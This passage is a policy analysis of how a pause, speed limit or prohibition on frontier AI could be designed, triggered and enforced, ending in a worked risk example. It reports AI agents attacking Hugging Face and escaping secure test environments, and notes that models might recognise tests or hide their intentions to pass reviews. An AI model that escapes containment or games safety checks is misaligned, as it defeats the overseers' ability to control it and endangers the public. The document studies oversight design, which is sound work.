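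A halt also affects people who have not agreed to it. Bostrom points out that the old, the sick and the poor have more to gain and less to lose from an early launch than the young and comfortable. A cancer patient could reasonably object to a delay imposed without her consent. Supporters of a halt can reply that endangering someone is worse than failing to rescue them. Most people accept that distinction in everyday life, but it has less force when a government forbids the rescue.

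### What one must believe

To accept the argument, one must believe that there is a credible way for more capable models to cause irreversible harm, that the available evidence leaves the risk above any limit one would accept, and that a halt would reduce the danger by enough to justify what people lose in the meantime. Accepting it doesn't require believing that catastrophe is likely, or that no one will ever be able to demonstrate safety.

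Any one of several beliefs is enough reason to reject the argument. A person might think that the gains justify a risk of several percent, that smaller accidents would give enough warning, or that a halt would leave development to more reckless people. They might also be confident that the models now in development are too weak to cause a catastrophe. That was METR's main reason for agreeing that the risk was low, but it will become weaker as models improve.

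Each of these is a substantive claim that a developer could state and defend. Collman and colleagues ask developers to do so if they decide to continue, and even a firm opponent of stopping has little reason to object to that request.

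## How a pause or prohibition would start, end and be enforced

A government that decided to stop frontier development would need a rule stating which work must stop, what triggers the stop, who orders it, how inspectors check it and when work may resume. The condition for resuming is the hardest part to write while nobody can verify the risk. A pause may never end if developers must first prove their models safe, and a fixed end date could arrive with the models no safer.

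### The parts of a pause

A government can halt the training of models, their use inside the companies that develop them, or their release. A halt to release is the easiest to check because anyone can see whether a model is on sale, but it would not have prevented the hacking incidents of 2026 because those models were still in testing. A halt to training leaves existing models in use, and researchers can still use them to find better methods for the next models. To slow that research, a rule has to restrict how companies use their models internally, which outsiders can hardly see.

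A pause could be triggered by a date, an incident, the amount of computation in a training run, or a test result. A test result has to be convincing enough to justify a very expensive order. *International Agreements on AI Safety* (Scholefield, Martin and Barten, 2025) describes a suggestion by the researcher Luca Righetti. He would start from a result that would persuade policymakers and the public to intervene, such as a controlled trial showing that non-experts could make a biological weapon with a model's help, and work backwards to a practical test. This approach suits a regulator who has to prove danger. If developers have to prove safety instead, the pause is the default and needs no trigger.

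| Design | What ends it | Weakness when nobody can verify the risk |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed pause | A date | It ends on time even if nothing is safer |
| Conditional pause | A finding that some condition holds | It lasts as long as the condition is unmet |
| Speed limit | Nothing, but each new step has to wait | Development continues without proof of safety |
| Prohibition | A new law or treaty | It needs a clear definition of what is banned |

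The best-known call for a fixed pause came in March 2023, when the Future of Life Institute, a campaigning organisation, published an open letter asking developers to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4 for at least six months. No leading company did so. Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, argues that slowing down made little sense then because models could not yet act coherently as agents or deceive anyone to a significant degree, so researchers would have had little to study. He thinks researchers could learn a great deal from today's models, and that an extra year or two could greatly reduce the risk.

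Progress can also build up during a fixed pause. If the supply of computing power doubles during a year without training, the first training run afterwards can be twice as large as the last one before the pause, and developers will have had a year to think of better methods.

### California's nuclear moratorium

California has had a conditional pause on new nuclear plants for half a century. Days before the state voted in June 1976 on Proposition 15, which would have severely restricted nuclear power, Governor Jerry Brown signed a milder set of laws. Voters then rejected the proposition by about two to one. One of the laws barred the state from approving any new nuclear plant until its Energy Commission found that the federal government had approved a demonstrated technology for disposing of high-level waste, which is mostly spent fuel.

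The law was easy to enforce because a nuclear plant needs a permit and takes years to build in full view, and an official can say whether the federal government has approved a method of disposal. The law also exempted plants that were already well advanced, so reactors at San Onofre and Diablo Canyon started up in the 1980s. But it stopped Sundesert, a plant San Diego Gas & Electric wanted to build. In 1978 the Energy Commission found that the condition had not been met, the legislature refused to exempt the plant, and the company abandoned it.

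Two utilities challenged the law, and in 1983 the Supreme Court unanimously upheld it in *Pacific Gas & Electric v. State Energy Resources Conservation and Development Commission*. Congress had reserved the radiation safety of nuclear plants for the federal government but left the states to judge whether a plant made economic sense. California argued that its law was economic because a plant with nowhere to send spent fuel might face unpredictable costs or have to shut down. The Court accepted this argument but said that a state could not have imposed the same moratorium out of concern for safety.

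If Congress reserved AI safety for the federal government, an American state that wanted to pause AI might have to justify the pause on economic grounds, even if it was plainly meant to prevent a catastrophe.

The condition looked achievable at the time of the ruling. Congress had just passed a law requiring the federal government to begin accepting spent fuel in 1998. In 1987 Congress chose Yucca Mountain in Nevada as the only site to study. Nevada fought the plan, and the Obama administration abandoned it in 2010. The New Mexico repository that opened in 1999 takes waste from weapons programmes, not spent fuel. The United States therefore has nowhere to dispose of spent fuel permanently, and California's moratorium was still law in 2025.

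Finland has built a deep repository for spent fuel, so the obstacle is not purely technical. The condition became a lasting ban because the utilities that wanted to build could not meet it themselves. They depended on the federal government, which depended on Nevada. An AI pause would have the same defect if it ended only when, for example, rival governments agreed on a common standard.

It is hard to know how many reactors the law prevented. American utilities also stopped ordering reactors after 1978 in states without a moratorium, mainly because of cost and weak demand. But the moratorium outlasted the circumstances in which legislators passed it, and later supporters of nuclear power had to overcome it.

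Other states ended similar moratoriums without solving the waste problem. Wisconsin repealed its law in 2016. In 2017 Kentucky replaced its requirement for permanent disposal with one for a storage plan. A conditional ban can thus end because legislators lose interest in the condition, so an AI pause might not hold until the science is ready.

### Proposals to prohibit or halt

The *Statement on Superintelligence*, which the Future of Life Institute published in October 2025, calls for a prohibition on developing superintelligence. The prohibition would last until there is "broad scientific consensus that it will be done safely and controllably" and "strong public buy-in". Its signatories include the AI researchers Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio.

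The statement's conditions for ending its prohibition are vaguer than California's. It is one sentence long and doesn't specify who would decide when a consensus exists or how broad it must be. A government could fill those gaps with a panel of scientists and a referendum, but the panel would face the same lack of data as a regulator. Still, the starting point is sensible because the prohibition would not cover today's models or narrower systems.

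Scholefield and colleagues propose a treaty that would let most development continue under supervision. A developer that wanted to exceed a set amount of training computation would have its models, information security and governance audited. An international network of AI safety institutes would oversee the audits and could pause development if it judged the risks unacceptable. As in the EU's rules, the computation threshold determines which developers face scrutiny, while the decision to pause depends on a judgement about risk. The network would have to make that judgement on weak evidence. Britain's AI Security Institute, which would presumably belong to the network, has said that current tests cannot certify a system as safe.

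Other treaty proposals add more thresholds. One would reserve large training runs for a joint international laboratory and forbid still larger ones unconditionally. Another would prohibit development above an "unacceptable risk" level until adequate methods of control exist. Most proposals allow for revising the thresholds as training becomes more efficient. One plan has governments meet at least once a year to do this, while the researchers Lennart Heim and Leonie Koessler suggest that a revision may be necessary every couple of months. A treaty organisation would find it very difficult to revise thresholds that often.

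### Proposals to slow down

In late July 2026, more than 1,000 employees of frontier AI companies signed an open letter called *Pacing the Frontier*. It asked the US government to support an international effort to develop the tools needed to "deliberately pace the frontier of automated AI development". The letter did not specify when those tools should be used to slow development.

The AI Futures Project, a research group that forecasts AI development, responded a week later with a plan for the United States. *How to pace the US frontier* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026) argues that the government could start almost immediately, with little preparation, and sets out four options.

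- A temporary pause on improving frontier models. The government could enforce it by making companies spend all their computing power on inference, meaning running finished models, for outside customers.
- Minimum shares of computing power, for example 70% for outside customers and 25% for safety research. Companies would have to publish the code and results of the safety research, with few exceptions, so that they would gain little by disguising other work as safety.
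- A limit on which models may help with AI research. Companies could use only those that had finished training some months earlier, perhaps nine.
- A maximum level of risk, which outside assessors would enforce. The example is a 1% existential risk per month.

Lifland and colleagues think setting a maximum level of risk is the best option if regulators could do it well, but they admit that risk assessment is subjective and that a careless or malicious government could abuse it. Their example, a risk of 1% a month, is very permissive. It comes to about 11% a year, more than a thousand times the limit of one in ten thousand, and an assessor still could not verify it.

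The other three options depend on dates or quantities of computing power rather than on risk, which makes them much more practical. Under the minimum shares, a large company could still do a substantial training run, since 5% of a million chips is 50,000. The plan therefore has the government measure how capable models are becoming and adjust the shares if progress is too fast.

### Amodei's speed limit

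Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, described a similar idea in two essays. In September, he wrote that companies had to improve their models more slowly because AI was increasingly helping to build its successors and because OpenAI's agents had attacked Hugging Face. He feared that within 6 to 12 months a more capable swarm of such agents could take over a large part of the internet's computers. He proposed that outside evaluators work inside each company with access like an employee's, that companies in democracies agree on common standards and limits on the rate of progress, and that democratic governments try to coordinate with authoritarian ones.

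In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, published at the end of November, Amodei (2026) calls a pause "both infeasible and undesirable". His reasons are that authoritarian states must not build powerful AI first, that the benefits are great, and that safe development is possible. He adds that Anthropic would stop if it came to believe otherwise. He proposes legislation that would include risk assessments, testing and embedded evaluators, and would let the government block the release, training or internal use of a model that presents an unacceptable risk.

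The newest element is a waiting period of perhaps 60 to 90 days, during which a company could not use a significantly more capable model to improve future ones. A qualified agency could extend the wait. BNN Bloomberg's *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put 'speed limit' on AI* (2026) reported that Anthropic would start with 14 days. The company may still use the model for safety and security work during that time.

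An inspector can check compliance with a waiting period from the date training ended and the records of how staff used the model afterwards, without measuring risk or deciding that the model is safe. It is harder to decide what counts as research on capabilities. A better method for finding a model's mistakes may make the model both safer and more capable, and a company in a hurry would describe the work as safety research. The company could also release improvements in small steps and argue that none of them is "significantly" more capable.

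In *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*, Lifland (2026) estimated how much time such rules would gain. The figures below are medians from the AI Futures Project's model, which Lifland says has high uncertainty.

| Measure | Delay to AI that fully automates AI research | Delay to AI that can do nearly all white-collar work |
|---|---|---|
| Wait of 60 to 90 days for every new model, from January 2027 | About 2 months | About 3.5 to 5 months |
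| Wait of 14 days for every new model | About 2 weeks | About 4 weeks |

The delays are short because research continues during a wait, with staff using the previous model, which is nearly as good. Lifland supports the idea but wants a longer period, and would rather limit the computing power that companies use for AI research than block models whose safety measures lag. The AI Futures Project also wants a pause on AI research as soon as possible, followed by an attempt to negotiate a slowdown with China.

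Häggström (2026) is harsher in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*. He had compared the industry to a car doing 90 km/h through fog near the edge of the Grand Canyon, which Amodei proposed to slow to about 50. After reading the November essay, he changed the second figure to 85. Even if AI needed six more generations of Claude to reach a dangerous level, a 14-day wait for each would add only 84 days.

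That is a fair criticism of a 14-day pause as a safety measure. The pause would still have some value as an experiment, because it would show whether a company can separate capabilities research from safety work in practice, which a law would depend on.

Anthropic also took steps closer to an ordinary pause. *Anthropic CEO delays model training, urges AI guardrails* (Lotz, 2026) reports that the company put off pretraining its next model until at least January. Pretraining is the long first stage in which a model learns from text. Parekh's *AI* (2026), a newsletter post on the essay, says the delay is at least six weeks and was not caused by an incident. The company has also stopped general releases of new frontier models until its filters against misuse improve. In Lifland's model, the pretraining delay slows AI progress by only two or three days, because other research continues in the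 meantime and pretraining is only one source of progress. He thinks this is a slight underestimate.

### OpenAI's two pauses

OpenAI stopped some of its work twice in 2026. After the Hugging Face incident in July, it immediately shut down frontier models in its research clusters where they could run code or use tools that might reach the internet, then reviewed the work case by case. The other time, it paused reinforcement learning for two weeks on the latest models it meant to release. Fortune's *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (2026) noted that smaller runs continued.

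As conditions of the pause, OpenAI required stronger isolation between its models and the internet, and wider monitoring of what the models did. If the monitoring flagged a likely breach of a critical security boundary and staff could not determine within 30 minutes whether it was a false alarm, they were expected to stop the activity. OpenAI estimated that the monitoring used about 20% as much computing power as the work being monitored. Before resuming its largest run, it also wanted more evidence that its models behaved as intended.

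About three weeks after that run resumed, OpenAI's agents escaped a secure test environment again. The security upgrades made after the first incident had been insufficient, according to *OpenAI pauses training a second time after saying its AI agents escaped* (Kahn, 2026). OpenAI itself had decided that its safeguards were ready, and it had to correct that decision within a month. An outside inspector might have made the same mistake, but would have had less reason to hurry.

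The second pause covered training and evaluation of the most capable models, and lasted from 20 September to 1 October. BNN Bloomberg's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026) reported that OpenAI had tightened security and barred internet access during training. In *Managing frontier AI risk*, OpenAI described a central system that can stop a job's model output within 35 seconds of an order to halt. These are better conditions for a regulator to adopt than "more evidence of alignment", because an inspector can test whether a training cluster is connected to the internet and how long the system takes to stop a job's output.

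Outsiders could verify little about either pause. Liu (刘, 2026), in *"急踩刹车"，OpenAI暂缓前沿模型训练两周*, a report for the Chinese news outlet Yicai, describes doubts people posted online after the first one. They asked how anyone outside OpenAI could tell that the work was complete. Some suspected the pause was marketing, or wondered whether companies would start citing safety to explain training runs that had gone badly. Nothing supports that suspicion in OpenAI's case, but outsiders could not rule it out.

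Helen Toner, a former member of OpenAI's board, saw the first pause as a good sign. Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026) reports her view that pacing should mean taking enough time to meet a reasonable safety standard, not necessarily a fixed delay. Axios adds that market pressure would affect how long such efforts last.

### Why Anthropic dropped its commitment to pause

Anthropic's original 2023 policy committed it to pause training if its models became more dangerous than its safeguards could handle. The company removed that commitment in February 2026. It argued that if one developer stopped while others continued without strong safeguards, the least careful developers would set the pace, and the one that stopped could no longer do useful safety research. It still promises to delay if it is clearly ahead of its competitors.

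Whether a pause by one developer makes the world safer depends on how a catastrophe would come about. Suppose a careful developer has a 5% chance of causing one and a careless developer has a 20% chance. If only the first to build a very powerful system could cause a catastrophe, and each is equally likely to be first, the risk is 12.5%. If the careful developer pauses, the careless one will be first and the risk rises to 20%, so Anthropic's argument is right in this case.

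But if each company's models can cause a separate catastrophe, for example by escaping during a test, the chance of at least one catastrophe is 24%, and a pause by the careful company lowers it to 20%. The incidents of 2026 were of this kind. Anthropic's argument also assumes a pause would not persuade anyone else to slow down, whereas Amodei's essays rely heavily on the idea that good practice at one company spreads to others.

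Chris Painter of METR told *Time* magazine that the change showed methods for assessing and reducing risk were not keeping up with the models. He also worried that without fixed points at which a company must act, danger could rise gradually without ever causing alarm. A promise to pause is most valuable under competitive pressure, but the remaining commitment to delay applies only when that pressure is low. Parekh reports Amodei's estimate that the leading American companies are rarely more than a few months apart, so the commitment may seldom apply.

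The six-week delay in November shows that Anthropic will still accept a small setback on its own, though Amodei considers it a large one given how close the competition is. A company that can delay six weeks by itself may still be unable to delay a year, and Lifland thinks that reducing the risk to a very low level would take many years.

A common rule would remove much of the disadvantage, but companies cannot simply agree on one, because American competition law restricts agreements between rivals to hold back products. Amodei says some useful forms of coordination would need government support. In June 2026 Anthropic suggested a global mechanism for slowing or pausing AI, loosely modelled on the treaties about intermediate-range nuclear missiles. Scientific American's *Anthropic warns AI could soon start improving itself* said the proposal gave few specifics, though Anthropic did say that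 all the leading companies would have to take part and be able to show they were complying.

### What an inspector can see

Under the 1987 Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces Treaty, the United States and the Soviet Union destroyed 2,692 missiles, and each stationed inspectors outside one of the other's factories to check what left by road or rail. Trained AI models are harder to count because they are files that someone can copy. Most plans for enforcing an AI pause therefore rely on chips, which are easier to track because a few companies make the most advanced ones, and large numbers of them need buildings, cooling and a great deal of electricity.

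How much an inspector can see depends on where the limit is set. Nvidia's H100, a common AI chip, can perform about 10¹⁵ operations per second at peak, and perhaps 40% of that during training. The table shows roughly how many H100s a developer would need to reach each total in 100 days, and how much power they would draw if each used 1.4 kilowatts, including cooling.

| Training computation | H100 chips for 100 days | Electricity |
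|---|---|---|
| 10²³ operations | About 30 | 40 kilowatts |
| 10²⁴ operations | About 300 | 400 kilowatts |
| 10²⁵ operations | About 3,000 | 4 megawatts |
| 10²⁶ operations | About 30,000 | 40 megawatts |

A site with 30,000 chips is hard to hide from satellites, electricity companies and chip suppliers, but one with 300 could fit in an ordinary office building. Scholefield and colleagues found proposed treaty thresholds ranging from 10²⁵ operations down to 10²¹. A single H100 could perform 10²¹ operations in about a month, so a threshold that low would be almost impossible to enforce without tracking every chip.

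Inspectors may be able to see that a data centre is running without knowing what it is doing. Reinforcement learning makes training harder to distinguish from serving customers, because the model spends much of its training producing answers. Inspectors could compare the centre's total computing power with the company's records of customer use, then ask about the difference. They would need access to the centre's logs and some protection against false ones. Cutting-edge chips could in principle keep their own secure records, though governments would have to trust the chips' designers.

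Inspectors have to work inside the company to enforce speed limits and halts to internal research. Amodei compares his embedded evaluators to the supervisors that regulators sometimes place in banks. An evaluator with a desk, a login and a right to talk to staff could find out whether researchers were using a new model too soon. Lifland and colleagues point out that auditors would need to identify which uses of a model automate AI research. Staff now use models for nearly all their code, so another AI system would probably have to sort through the usage records.

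Enforcement between countries is weaker still. The United States could order its own companies to stop, but it could not place evaluators in Chinese laboratories without China's consent. The two governments have agreed on steps towards a hotline for reporting AI incidents, which is far short of inspections. Amodei puts the American lead at 6 to 12 months at most. A longer domestic pause could let Chinese developers overtake American ones, although Lifland and colleagues argue that it would slow Chinese developers too, because the American models they could learn from or steal would be less capable.

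Export controls on chips could lengthen the American lead over China, and Amodei wants to keep them. They also give China less reason to accept limits that would preserve that lead. A treaty would have to offer China something in return, such as matching limits on American companies, with Chinese inspectors able to check compliance. The companies would be reluctant to let those inspectors near their most valuable secrets.

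### Who would gain from a pause

When the leaders of an industry ask for regulation, people reasonably suspect regulatory capture, in which companies shape the rules to suit themselves. Amodei acknowledges that critics have accused Anthropic of this. A halt to training would be especially convenient for the leading companies, which could keep selling their existing models while nobody was allowed to build a better one. Anthropic's share price rose about 8% in early trading after it announced its delay and its proposals, so investors did not seem to think them very costly. But one morning's trading is weak evidence, since many other things affect a share price.

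The charge of favouring large companies fits some rules better than others. A licence that requires an expensive safety case would favour them, as would a threshold that stopped every developer just below the best existing model. A waiting period that covers only the most capable models slows the leaders and lets smaller companies catch up, as does the AI Futures Project's limit on which models may help with research. Amodei's proposed law would also apply only to companies at or near the frontier.

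Who decides when the pause ends matters even more. If the leading companies supply the experts, design the tests and judge the results, they can end it when it suits them. Evaluators who work inside a company may also come to depend on it for access and future jobs. A government could reduce these risks by appointing and paying the evaluators, moving them between companies every year or two, and publishing the reasons for each decision to resume. These measures would be worth having even if every company that asked for a pause were sincere, because the public cannot check whether they are.

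## One hypothetical model under each rule

An invented AI model is subject to a limit of 1 in 10,000 per year on the probability of a catastrophe, defined here as an event that kills 10 million people. The developer and the regulator agree that the evidence leaves a 90% chance that the model is "safe", with a yearly risk of 1 in 100,000, and a 10% chance that it is "unsafe", with a yearly risk of 1 in 100. The figures for this model are made up, and real evidence would never reduce to two possibilities, but two are enough to show where the rules lead to different decisions.

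### "Probably complies" and expected risk

The model probably complies, since there is a 90% chance that its risk is a tenth of the limit. But its expected risk, the average weighted by likelihood, is

0.9 × 0.00001 + 0.1 × 0.01 ≈ 0.001

or about one in 1,000, which is ten times the limit. Nearly all of it comes from the 10% chance that the model is unsafe.

The verdicts differ because "probably complies" doesn't reflect how far above the limit the risk might be. If 1,000 models had the same evidence, and 900 were safe and 100 unsafe, a regulator who approved every model that probably complies would approve them all. The unsafe ones would together cause about one catastrophe a year, compared with one every ten years if all 1,000 models exactly met the limit. Conversely, a model with a known annual risk of 2 in 10,000 would certainly break the limit, yet its risk would be a fifth of the hypothetical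 model's average risk.

A regulator who wants fewer catastrophes should therefore use expected risk. Bishop, Bloomfield and colleagues (2011), in *Toward a Formalism for Conservative Claims about the Dependability of Software-Based Systems*, recommend the same for software, because expected risk is an average that includes the expert's doubt about the claim. Bloomfield, Littlewood and Wright (2007), in *Confidence*, asked 12 experts to judge a safety system. Three thought it very unreliable. The other nine were about 90% confident that it would fail less than once per 100 times it was needed, but their average probability of failure was about one in 100, at the edge of the permitted band.

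The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) also set its safety goals in terms of the mean, to allow for uncertainty (Travers 1999, *Modifications to the Safety Goal Policy Statement*). This choice can decide whether reactors meet a limit. In figures from Apostolakis, a specialist in nuclear risk, one core-damage accident in 3,839 American reactor-years gives a mean of 2.6 in 10,000 per year, with a 90% range from 0.14 to 7.8 in 10,000. Against a limit of one in 10,000, the reactors would fail on the mean but pass at the low end of the range. Apostolakis rejects the estimate because the industry changed so much after the accident that the old record no longer describes its reactors. The NRC also treats its safety goals as goals, not limits, so the precedent supports using the mean to guide a decision more than it supports an automatic ban.

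A deeper objection is that nobody can assign the 90% and the 10% at all. *Dark Speculation* (2025) argues that nobody has yet imagined some of the relevant events with frontier AI, so analysts cannot list them or give them probabilities. This is a good reason to distrust any exact figure, but a regulator can still work backwards from the limit. In this example, the chance that the model is unsafe must be below about 0.9% to meet the limit, and judging whether the evidence supports that is easier than choosing between 5% and 10%.

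Even that calculation needs a figure for the unsafe case. If the experts say only that they are 90% confident in a risk of 1 in 100,000, the worst possibility is that an unsafe model is certain to cause a catastrophe. Bishop and his co-authors give the worst-case average risk as x + y − xy, where y is the claimed risk and x is the doubt about that claim. Here it is about 10% a year.

### Adding a safety review

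Suppose an outside review passes 95% of safe models and 40% of unsafe ones. Of the 1,000 models, 855 safe ones and 40 unsafe ones would pass. A model that passes therefore has a 4.5% chance of being unsafe (40 ÷ 895), and its expected risk is about 4.6 in 10,000, which is less than half the risk before the review but still over the limit. The review would also fail 105 models, 45 of them safe.

To find out how good the review must be, let k be the number of the 100 unsafe models that pass. The average risk of the models that pass must satisfy

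(855 × 0.00001 + k × 0.01) ÷ (855 + k) ≤ 0.0001

which gives a k of at most 7.8. The review may therefore pass no more than about 8% of unsafe models. If an unsafe model's yearly risk were 1 in 10 instead of 1 in 100, the review could pass only about 0.8%.

A regulator could test the reviewers by giving them models deliberately made unsafe. The reviewers would have to reject about 38 such models in a row to show with 95% confidence that they pass fewer than 8% of them, and about 390 to show that they pass fewer than 0.8%. Even then, a model that became dangerous by accident might be harder to spot.

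Another option is to repeat the review. If three reviews had the same error rates and their errors were independent, a model that passed all three would have an expected risk of about 0.9 in 10,000, just within the limit. But reviewers who use similar tests will probably miss the same problems, as separate teams of programmers did.

### What each rule decides

Under ALARP, the developer may release the model once it has added every safeguard whose cost is not grossly disproportionate to its benefit. At $10 million per death prevented, a safeguard that halves the risk is worth $500 million a year if the model is safe and about $50 billion on average. If the safeguard cost $200 million, the developer would have to adopt it on either figure. If it cost $20 billion, the developer could refuse if it were sure the model was safe, but not if it used the average. Even with the safeguard, the risk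 before any review would be about 5 in 10,000.

Most of this model's expected risk comes from doubt, so better evidence may be worth more than another safeguard. Bloomfield and his co-authors describe a companion to ALARP, "as confident as reasonably practicable", which would require operators to reduce doubt as well as risk. They had proposed it for the British nuclear industry, which had not adopted it when they wrote. Applied to AI, it would give a regulator grounds to demand the outside review even if the developer had already installed every reasonable safeguard.

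A process rule allows release if the developer has run the required tests, kept the records and dealt with the failures it found. The 10% chance that the model is unsafe affects the decision only if the rule requires the developer to act on it.

Suppose a capability threshold limits the model's score on planning a biological attack to 80%. The model scores 75% after the safety margin, as in the earlier example of the EU's code, so it passes. It would fail if the limit were 70%, even though the model and the evidence would be the same.

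If the developer has to prove that the model more likely than not meets the limit, a 90% probability is easily enough. Under a 95% standard, the developer fails at first, but passing the review raises the probability to 95.5%, and the regulator must then approve a model whose expected risk is more than four times the limit. A standard of proof that sounds strict can therefore be too weak if an unsafe model would be dangerous enough. In this example, the standard would have to be about 99.1% to keep the expected risk within the limit.

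Developers would find 99.1% very hard to reach, because the doubts at each step of an argument add up. Ten independent steps, each 99% certain, give about 90% confidence in the conclusion, and reaching 99.1% would take about 99.9% certainty in each. For part of a sample safety case, *Assessing confidence in frontier AI safety cases* (2025) got 20% confidence in the conclusion by multiplying the probabilities and zero by subtracting every doubt. The paper also warns that 95% confidence in the top claim may be too little for a high-risk system.

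If a pause lasts until the expected risk is below one in ten thousand, the model can't end the pause by passing the present review, but it could by passing a stricter one that lets through fewer than 8% of unsafe models. Before any review, keeping the model off the market prevents about 10,000 deaths a year on average. If the model is safe, keeping it off the market prevents only about 100 deaths a year, and the harm from delaying medical research may be greater than that.

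The benefit is smaller still if rivals keep going. *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (Gan, 2026) models three competing developers whose race leads to a 75% chance of catastrophe. When one slows to the pace that would suit all three, the others slow only part of the way, and the risk falls by 27% as much as it would under a common rule. These figures depend on assumptions that Gan calls illustrative, but they suggest that a pause on one model should not be credited with removing all of that model's risk.

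### A looser limit, with small-scale use first

The regulator could instead raise the limit to one in 1,000. The model's expected risk is slightly above this limit before the review and falls to 4.6 in 10,000 if the model passes. Meeting the limit this way is a weaker result than verifying it from experience.

Littlewood and Strigini suggest that some systems could have a less stringent requirement, at least early in their operational life. They want whoever makes that choice to present it openly as a decision about acceptable risk, without overstating the technical evidence. *Bounding the Black Box* (2026) likewise argues that engineers cannot decide the acceptable failure rate for high-risk AI, and that no major jurisdiction has yet made that decision publicly.

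Britain loosened a target in this way for the software that shuts down the Sizewell B reactor. The software was originally required to fail no more than once in 10,000 demands. Experts could not agree that the evidence supported this, so engineers reviewed the rest of the plant's safety case and found that once in 1,000 would be enough, partly because they could claim higher reliability for a simpler backup system. The regulators licensed the reactor on that basis, and extensive testing later supported the looser figure. The backup made up for the weaker claim about the software, but loosening the limit for an AI model with no equivalent backup would expose the public to more risk.

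Limiting the model to small-scale use could provide some of the missing protection. If risk rose in proportion to use, running the model at a fifth of its planned scale would cut its expected risk to about 0.9 in 10,000, within the original limit. The risk of misuse by customers may be roughly proportional to use, but the risk of escape during a test is not, because the model could escape before it has any customers.

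The other purpose of starting small is to learn. Koopman and Wagner (2020), in *Positive Trust Balance for Self-Driving Car Deployment*, would allow a car onto the road when its expected safety is acceptable but uncertain, if feedback from use can quickly reduce the uncertainty. *The Impact of Operational-Data Fidelity when Assessing Safety-Critical Autonomous-Vehicle Software* (2026) describes a version called "confidence bootstrapping", in which staged deployment limits the early risk while safe driving improves a cautious forecast of the car's performance.

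Even at full scale, a year without a catastrophe would reduce the chance that the AI model is unsafe only from 4.47% to 4.43%, and reaching the original limit this way would take about 160 years. Bishop and his co-authors found much faster gains in one example, where ten successful demands cut the worst-case estimate from 10% to 0.4%. That estimate fell quickly because it had allowed for a system that always fails, which a few successes can rule out much more easily than a system that fails once a century.

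Inspectors would therefore have to look for lesser warning signs, such as attempts to get around security. Suppose 90% of unsafe models and 5% of safe ones would show such a sign during a year of small-scale use. A model that passed the review and then showed no sign during that year would have about a 0.5% chance of being unsafe and an expected risk of about 0.6 in 10,000, which would meet the original limit. But a model that hid its intentions until it had wider access would also pass, so the 90% is very optimistic.

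Evidence from a trial may not apply to the next version either. In one example in *Assessing Safety-Critical Systems from Operational Testing* (2020), a self-driving car completes 69 million miles without a death, and its developer is 80% confident that a new version is safer. Under conservative assumptions, the new version must still drive another 69 million miles without a death to support the same safety claim. A developer that replaces its AI model every few months might never finish a trial.

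### The verdicts side by side

| Rule | Verdict on the invented model | What an inspector could check | Error it risks | Who bears the cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ALARP | Release with all reasonable safeguards | Whether the safeguards are in place and work in tests | Accepting a high remaining risk | The public |
| Process rule | Release if the records are in order | Test records, incident reports and audits | Approving careful work on an unsafe model | The public |
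| Capability threshold of 80% | Release | The test score and the margin | Putting the limit in the wrong place | The public if it is too high; the developer and users if it is too low |
| Developer must show compliance is more likely than not | Release | Whether the evidence exists and is genuine | Ignoring a small chance of a very high risk | The public |
| Developer must show compliance with 95% confidence | Refuse, then release after a passed review | The review's methods and its record on test models | Refusing a safe model before the review, or releasing an unsafe one after it | The developer and users, then the public |
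| Pause until expected risk meets the original limit | Keep waiting, even after a passed review | Whether the model is in use | Withholding a safe model | The developer and people who would have benefited |
| Looser limit of one in 1,000 | Small-scale release after a passed review | Who has access, and what the monitoring records | Trusting a trial that a dangerous model can pass | The public |

No inspector could check the 90% in any row.

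### Using the rules in sequence

The rules work better together because each can supply something another lacks. Koessler and colleagues note that exceeding a risk limit could trigger further tests or a report to the regulator instead of a ban. Travers describes nuclear safety tiers similar to HSE's three bands, except that the middle tier requires only measures whose benefits justify their cost. A regulator could combine these ideas as follows.

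1. A limit on training computation picks out the models that need scrutiny, including the invented one.
2. Process rules oblige the developer to test the model, keep records and report incidents, so that the later steps have evidence to work with.
3. A score above 50% on the attack-planning test triggers the outside review, and a score above 80% prohibits release. The invented model, at 75%, goes to review.
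4. The developer has the burden of proof. It must show an expected risk below one in ten thousand for full release, or below one in 1,000 for small-scale use. After a passed review, the model qualifies only for small-scale use.
5. During that period the developer must add any safeguard it cannot refuse under ALARP. A clean year leads to full release.
6. A failed review or a serious warning sign stops the model until the developer has fixed the cause and passed a better review.

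Some proposals already combine several of these steps. A framework that Americans for Responsible Innovation (2026) published in August would have the government set binding standards on a fixed cycle, examine developers itself and issue emergency orders subject to prompt court review. Developers would at first choose among accredited auditors, but in the final phase the government would assign them, so a company could no longer pick a lenient one.

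The order in which governments adopt the rules also matters. The Institute for Security and Technology (2026) criticised OpenAI's regulatory proposal for giving far more detail on how federal law would override state law than on the measurement methods, thresholds and assessors that the rest of the proposal depends on. If Congress enacted only the override, states would lose their own rules before the federal ones worked. The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index Summer 2026* (2026) found that even the fuller company frameworks still have some of the gaps described earlier.

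Several steps in the sequence still rest on judgement. Experts have to estimate the 10% chance that the model is unsafe and the 1 in 100 risk if it is. Someone has to decide which warning signs count and whether small-scale use contains the danger. Legislators have to choose the looser limit, which cannot be settled by measurement. The checks may also share a weakness, since a model that recognises tests could get through the capability test, the review and the trial in the same way.

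### Changing one input

Suppose the experts put the chance that the model is unsafe at 2% instead of 10%. The expected risk would fall to about 2.1 in 10,000 before the review and about 0.95 in 10,000 after a pass, the latter just within the original limit. The pause would end, and the model could skip the small-scale stage. The developer would also meet the 95% standard without any review. The verdicts under the process rule, the capability threshold and the weak standard of proof would stay the same, and the developer would still have to adopt the $200 million safeguard. The verdicts that change with the danger therefore also depend on whether an expert says 2% or 10%, and present evidence could hardly settle which is right.

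A different weakness appears if the chance stays at 10% but the yearly risk of an unsafe model rises from 1 in 100 to 1 in 10. The expected risk after a passed review is then about 4.5 in 1,000, so the model now fails even the looser limit. But the probability that it complies is still 95.5%, so a regulator bound by the 95% standard would still have to approve it.

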